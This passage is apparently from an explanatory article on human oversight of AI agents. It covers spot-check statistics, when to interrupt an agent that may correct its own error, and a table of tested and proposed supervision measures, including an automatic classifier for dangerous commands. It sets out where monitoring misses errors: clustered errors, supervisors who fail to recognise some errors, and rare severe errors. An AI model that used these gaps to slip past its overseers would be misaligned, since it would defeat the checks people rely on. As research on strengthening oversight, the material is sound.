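The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 20 clean checks, the error rate could still be as high as about 15%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 clean checks.

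These formulas assume that the supervisor picks outputs at random from all the work she wants to judge, that the checks are independent, and that she recognises every error she looks at. The last assumption is often false. If she recognises only 39% of errors, as people did with the silent defects in the coding experiment, she has about a 33% chance of catching one in 20 checks. The upper bound rises to roughly $3/(0.39n)$, or 2.6% after 300 clean checks.

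When errors are clustered, checks that are also clustered are not independent. Suppose the analyst reads five consecutive records in each of four places, and errors come in long runs. If one record is wrong, its neighbours are too, so her 20 checks are no more likely to find an error than four independent ones. Her chance of finding an error falls from 64% to 19%. If she checks only the first clinic's records, she cannot find dates that were swapped in the second clinic's.

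Choosing records at random from both clinics solves this problem for the finished file. But a clean result is weaker evidence that next month's work will be accurate, because one new misreading could affect thousands of records at once.

An average error rate doesn't show how much harm rare, severe errors do. If one output in 1,000 causes £100,000 of damage, the expected loss is £100 per output, compared with only 50p if 5% of outputs contain a mistake that costs £10. Checking 20 random outputs gives a 64% chance of finding at least one of the small mistakes but only a 2% chance of finding a disastrous one. A supervisor worried about such an error needs a safeguard that applies every time, such as software that blocks bulk deletions.

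### When to interrupt someone

Agents correct some of their own errors, so an immediate warning can waste the supervisor's time. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors that agents made while using websites and desktop programs. The agents corrected 725 of them (52%) without help. One agent typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar by mistake, noticed a step later, and returned to the airline's website three steps after that.

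The agents corrected 55% of their errors in the desktop set, which also included some browser tasks, and 33% in the web set. Successful corrections typically took two or three steps, though one took 78. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 66% of its desktop errors, compared with 46% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer agents may therefore need fewer interruptions for errors like these.

Let $q$ be the chance that an agent corrects an error within the next few steps, $I$ the cost of interrupting someone, and $W$ the extra harm if the error continues for those steps. Interrupting now costs $I$. Waiting and then interrupting only if the error remains costs $(1-q)(I+W)$ on average. It is better to interrupt now when

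$$W > \frac{q}{1-q}\,I$$

About half of the desktop corrections happened within two steps, so $q$ is roughly 0.27 for a two-step wait. If an interruption takes five minutes of the supervisor's time, waiting makes sense when two more steps would do less than about two minutes' worth of harm. A wrong click on a menu would probably do less harm than that, but texting 5,000 patients would do more. This calculation assumes that the software can detect the error and tell whether the agent has fixed it.

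An error can also do harm before the agent corrects it. If an agent sends a letter to the wrong patient and then to the right one, the wrong patient may already have read it.

An agent that corrects one error may still fail the task. Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they corrected all their errors, but 18% of those in which they corrected only some. That was no better than the 21% they completed when they corrected none.

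Duan and colleagues also built software that predicts, when an error occurs, whether the agent will correct it. About three in ten of its warnings would have been needless because the agent went on to fix the error. It also missed 25% to 41% of the errors that agents didn't fix, depending on the model.

A working alarm would probably do worse. This software started with errors that people and other AI models had already identified, but an alarm such as CURA also has to detect that something is wrong. The study didn't test any interventions or involve human supervisors, so it doesn't show whether waiting leads to better results.

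### Which measures have been tested

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 measures to support supervisors. The position paper reports no tests of its own, but other research supports some of the measures.

Moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of a task may help them catch errors. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy asked people in a flight simulator to monitor an automated engine display. After ten minutes of doing that job by hand, people detected more of the automation's later failures.

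The table compares the main measures with this evidence and with some earlier studies.

| Measure | Status | Evidence on catching errors |
|---|---|---|
| Decide first, or delay the AI's answer | Tested | Helped when the AI was wrong about meals, but no clear benefit with language-model text |
| Direct attention to likely problems | Tested | Drone warnings increased checking, but accuracy did not differ significantly |
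| Return to doing the task by hand | Tested | People detected more failures in a flight simulator |
| Reward careful checking | Partly tested | A bonus reduced overreliance in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study |
| Plant known errors | Partly tested | Practice with frequent targets and feedback helped in visual searches |
| Check actions automatically | Partly tested | Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, but this replaces human checking |
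| Require verification before risky actions | Pilot study | No published results from Sabri's comprehension gates |
| Ask what assumption an approval rests on | Proposed | None from these studies |
| Review related actions in batches | Proposed | None from these studies |
| Watch for faster reviews or fewer requests for information | Proposed | None from these studies |
| Schedule breaks, share shifts, or separate the reviewer from those who benefit | Proposed | None from these studies |

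Researchers have tested only some of these measures, mostly on short tasks where people made many similar decisions and the researchers knew the right answers. A supervisor who reviews one long analysis a week may respond differently.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and checking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its supervisor gets tired. Either measure could be misleading. For example, a reviewer may ask fewer questions because she has learned where to look.

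They recommend combining several measures, partly because breaks, audits and planted errors don't depend on the supervisor's judgment in the moment. But the combined measures take time. If the analyst wrote ten predictions a week at a minute each, and reviewed 20 random outputs and eight planted errors at three minutes each, she would spend 94 minutes a week. None of these experiments tested such a combination, so they don't show how many more errors she would catch in that time.
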